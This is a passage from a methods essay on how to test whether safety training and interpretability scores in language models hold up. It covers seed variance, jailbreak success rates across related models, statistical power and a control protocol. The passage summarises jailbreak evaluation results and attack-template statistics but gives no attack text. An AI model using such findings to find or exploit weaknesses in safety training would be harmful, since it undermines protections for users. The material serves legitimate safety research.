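Let $\sigma_{\text{run}}$ be 5 percentage points and $\sigma_{\text{prompt}}$ be 50, roughly its value when a model refuses half the time. Testing one model on 1,000 prompts gives a standard error of 5.2 points, and using 100,000 prompts lowers the error only to 5.0. Testing ten models on 100 prompts each also produces 1,000 replies, but the standard error is 2.2 points.

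Training runs can differ greatly on unfamiliar inputs. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times on the same data to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On familiar examples, every model scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On examples that swapped subject and object, scores ranged from 0% to 66.2%. These examples required a model to recognise that "the doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later research which found that the successful and unsuccessful models lay in separate regions of the space of possible weights, a pattern that researchers could find only by comparing multiple models.

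Safety results also vary between seeds, though less dramatically. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), a small Llama model's harmfulness score after the same fine-tuning was 0.73 or 0.82, depending on the seed. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) compares two seeds for three safety-training recipes and reports differences of up to 8 points in needless refusals. A finished model's replies also vary by chance. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that 5% to 12% of prompts switched between refusal and compliance across repeated sampling, even at temperature zero. Researchers can average out this variation with more prompts and replies, but they need more training runs to average out differences between seeds.

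#### Reruns from the same base model

Fine-tuning runs from the same base model are not fully independent. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, applied the same safety training to 75 base models of 1 billion parameters each, using two seeds per model. The base models came from 25 sets of pretraining data, with three pretraining runs per set. For every model, the team measured how often each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts succeeded, then correlated these success rates between models.

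Two models from the same pretraining run had a correlation of 0.984. Models from different pretraining runs on the same data had a correlation of 0.811, barely higher than the 0.779 for models trained on different data. The most successful of 91 attack templates was the same for both models in 67% of pairs that shared a pretraining run, but in only 27% of pairs that shared just the data. A team that repeated its safety training ten times on one base model could therefore find the same weaknesses every time and wrongly attribute them to the safety method.

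The overall success rate of jailbreaks depended less on the pretraining run than the pattern did. The data accounted for 49% of its variance, the pretraining run for 32%, and the safety-training seed for 19%. Among models with the same data, the correlation between two that share a base model is then $\rho = 32/(32+19) = 0.63$. When estimating an average, $m$ such models are worth about as much as this many independent ones:

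$$m_{\text{eff}} = \frac{m}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

With $m = 29$, the result is 1.6. This figure is rough because the variance shares have wide intervals, but no number of reruns on one base model can replace a second base model. The problem affects matched control runs less, because subtracting the control removes whatever the base model contributes equally to both runs.

This applies to claims about a method. A developer checking whether one particular model is safe to release doesn't need to know how another training run would have turned out, and can treat prompts as the unit of evidence. But if the claim is that the model resists new kinds of attack, attack families also count as units, because 500 prompts from one new family are only one example of a new kind of attack.

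### How many runs a correlation needs

Suppose researchers want to show that models with a higher internal score resist unfamiliar attacks better. Each independently trained model supplies one point, with its internal score on one axis and its refusal rate on the other. The usual approximation for the number of models needed to detect a correlation $r$ is

$$n \approx \left(\frac{z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta}}{\tanh^{-1} r}\right)^2 + 3$$

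For a two-sided test at the 5% level, $z_{\alpha/2}$ is 1.96. For 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the correlation if it exists, $z_{\beta}$ is 0.84. A correlation of 0.5 then gives

$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.96 + 0.84}{0.549}\right)^2 + 3 \approx 29$$

A correlation of 0.3 would need about 85 models, and one of 0.7 about 14.

A typical paper compares only two models, one before safety training and one after. Any two points lie on a straight line, so this comparison can't establish a correlation. Even with 29 models the estimate is rough, since an observed correlation of 0.5 would have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.16 to 0.73.

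#### Whether the internal score adds anything

A correlation of 0.5 would still not justify looking inside the model if ordinary refusal tests predicted the outcome just as well. Let $y$ be the refusal rate on unfamiliar attacks, $b$ the refusal rate on familiar ones and $s$ the internal score. The partial correlation measures what $s$ contributes once $b$ is known:

$$r_{ys\cdot b} = \frac{r_{ys} - r_{yb}\,r_{sb}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{yb}^2)(1-r_{sb}^2)}}$$

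If the internal score correlates with the outcome at $r_{ys} = 0.5$, and the refusal rate on familiar prompts correlates with each of them at 0.7, the partial correlation between score and outcome, controlling for refusal rate, is 0.02. The score then predicts the outcome only because it tracks the refusal rate, which anyone can measure without access to activations. If the correlation between score and refusal rate, $r_{sb}$, is 0.2 instead, the partial correlation is 0.51, and the score adds information that the behavioural test lacks. The comparison is fairest when both predictors have the same budget, since the hours spent on activations could have gone into more test prompts.

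### A protocol for the whole inference

The table describes a study that tests all five steps. Each row gives a rival explanation, a control that addresses it, and a result that would count against the claim.

| Step | Rival explanation | Control | Result against the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The difference is real | Chance, or the way researchers summarised the data | Several seeds for each condition, shared axes for all plots, and the same analysis on a network with random weights | The difference is no larger than the variation between seeds, or also appears in the random network |
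| 2. It concerns harm | Length, wording, subject or format | Harmful and benign prompts matched on these features, including harmless prompts in the style of harmful ones | The score follows the style when style and harm disagree |
| 3. It affects behaviour | The model doesn't use the signal, or any edit would disrupt it | Replace the safety-trained model's value along the direction with the control model's, and make edits of equal size along other meaningful directions | Refusals don't change, or the other edits change them as much |
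| 4. It holds on unfamiliar inputs | The score fits only known attacks, or repeats the behavioural tests | Attack families withheld from both the training and the internal measure, a prediction fixed before testing, and a rival prediction from behavioural tests alone | The prediction fails, or is no better than the behavioural one |
| 5. The safety content produced it | Fine-tuning in general | A matched control run for each safety run, from the same base model and with the same seed | The control runs change the score, or improve behaviour on the withheld attacks, by as much |

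The random network in the first row is a check on the analysis. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a brain-scanning experiment in which a standard analysis found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead salmon. Similarly, in a copy of BERT with random weights, several principal components of the activations correlated with whether a film review was positive, and a probe classified reviews better than chance. Correcting for the number of comparisons would probably remove those correlations, but the paper warns of harder cases, where an effect is much larger than expected by chance and still no larger than in a random network.

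The fourth row requires more than withholding an attack family from the safety training. If researchers fit a probe to examples of that attack, or choose the layer that works best on it, the internal score already contains information about the attack and is no longer a forecast. They should choose the layer, token, direction and threshold using familiar prompts, and write down the prediction before running the new attack. The prediction should be specific enough for the result to contradict it, such as "the score will correlate with refusals on this family at 0.4 or more, and adding it to the refusal rate on familiar prompts will reduce prediction error". Almost any result could be made to fit a vaguer prediction such as "models with a higher score will be safer".

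Before comparing their automated judge with human labels, Chang and colleagues predicted that it would be at least 90% accurate. It reached 88%, and they reported the miss. The judge mistook many refusals for compliance. It put the average success rate of jailbreaks at 52.8%, which the human labels lowered to 27.8%. An error that large could hide a real relationship between jailbreak success and an internal score, or create a false one if the judge's mistakes depend on how a model words its refusals.

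### Cost, and what to do first

A university group could run the protocol on small models. Liu and colleagues report that each fine-tuning run of a 1-billion-parameter model takes about four hours on an A100 graphics processor. If each run needs one processor, 29 safety runs and 29 matched controls would take about 230 processor-hours. Pretraining independent base models would take far more compute. Chang and colleagues cite a project in which pretraining one 7-billion-parameter model took about 15,000 A100-hours, so pretraining 29 would take about 435,000.

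Researchers can avoid that cost by using base models that have already been released. The 75 base models behind Chang and colleagues' study are public, as are the 150 safety-trained versions and the judge's labels for every prompt. Researchers could compute an internal score for these models and test whether it predicts which ones are jailbroken most often, without training anything. This would cover only part of the protocol, because the collection has no control runs and the attacks aren't wholly new: the safety data and the test prompts both draw on WildJailbreak. It is also unclear whether results from models this small would hold for frontier models, whose developers can't afford to repeat pretraining dozens of times.

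Several of the controls take very little effort and belong in any study. Researchers can fix the prediction in advance, set aside an attack family, use common axes and add existing baseline models to the plots without any extra training. Running the analysis on a random network takes minutes.

If a team has time for only one more training run, it should usually run the matched control. In the invented example, a second safety run would probably just confirm the rise of about 0.50, whereas the control run shows that most of the rise is unrelated to safety. If the original effect is small, such as a rise of 0.08 when scores vary by 0.05 between seeds, the team should first repeat the safety training to find out whether the effect is real.

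After that, two more seeds of both the safety run and the control give a first estimate of the variation between seeds. The next runs should use a different base model, because further seeds on the same one add little. The causal test in the third row can wait until the safety run shows a change that the control does not, because the effects of a change that any fine-tuning would produce aren't worth tracing.

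A team that can't do the control run can still test its safety method on a family of attacks left out of training and publish the refusal rates. A plot of the model's internals without the control would add little to that evidence.
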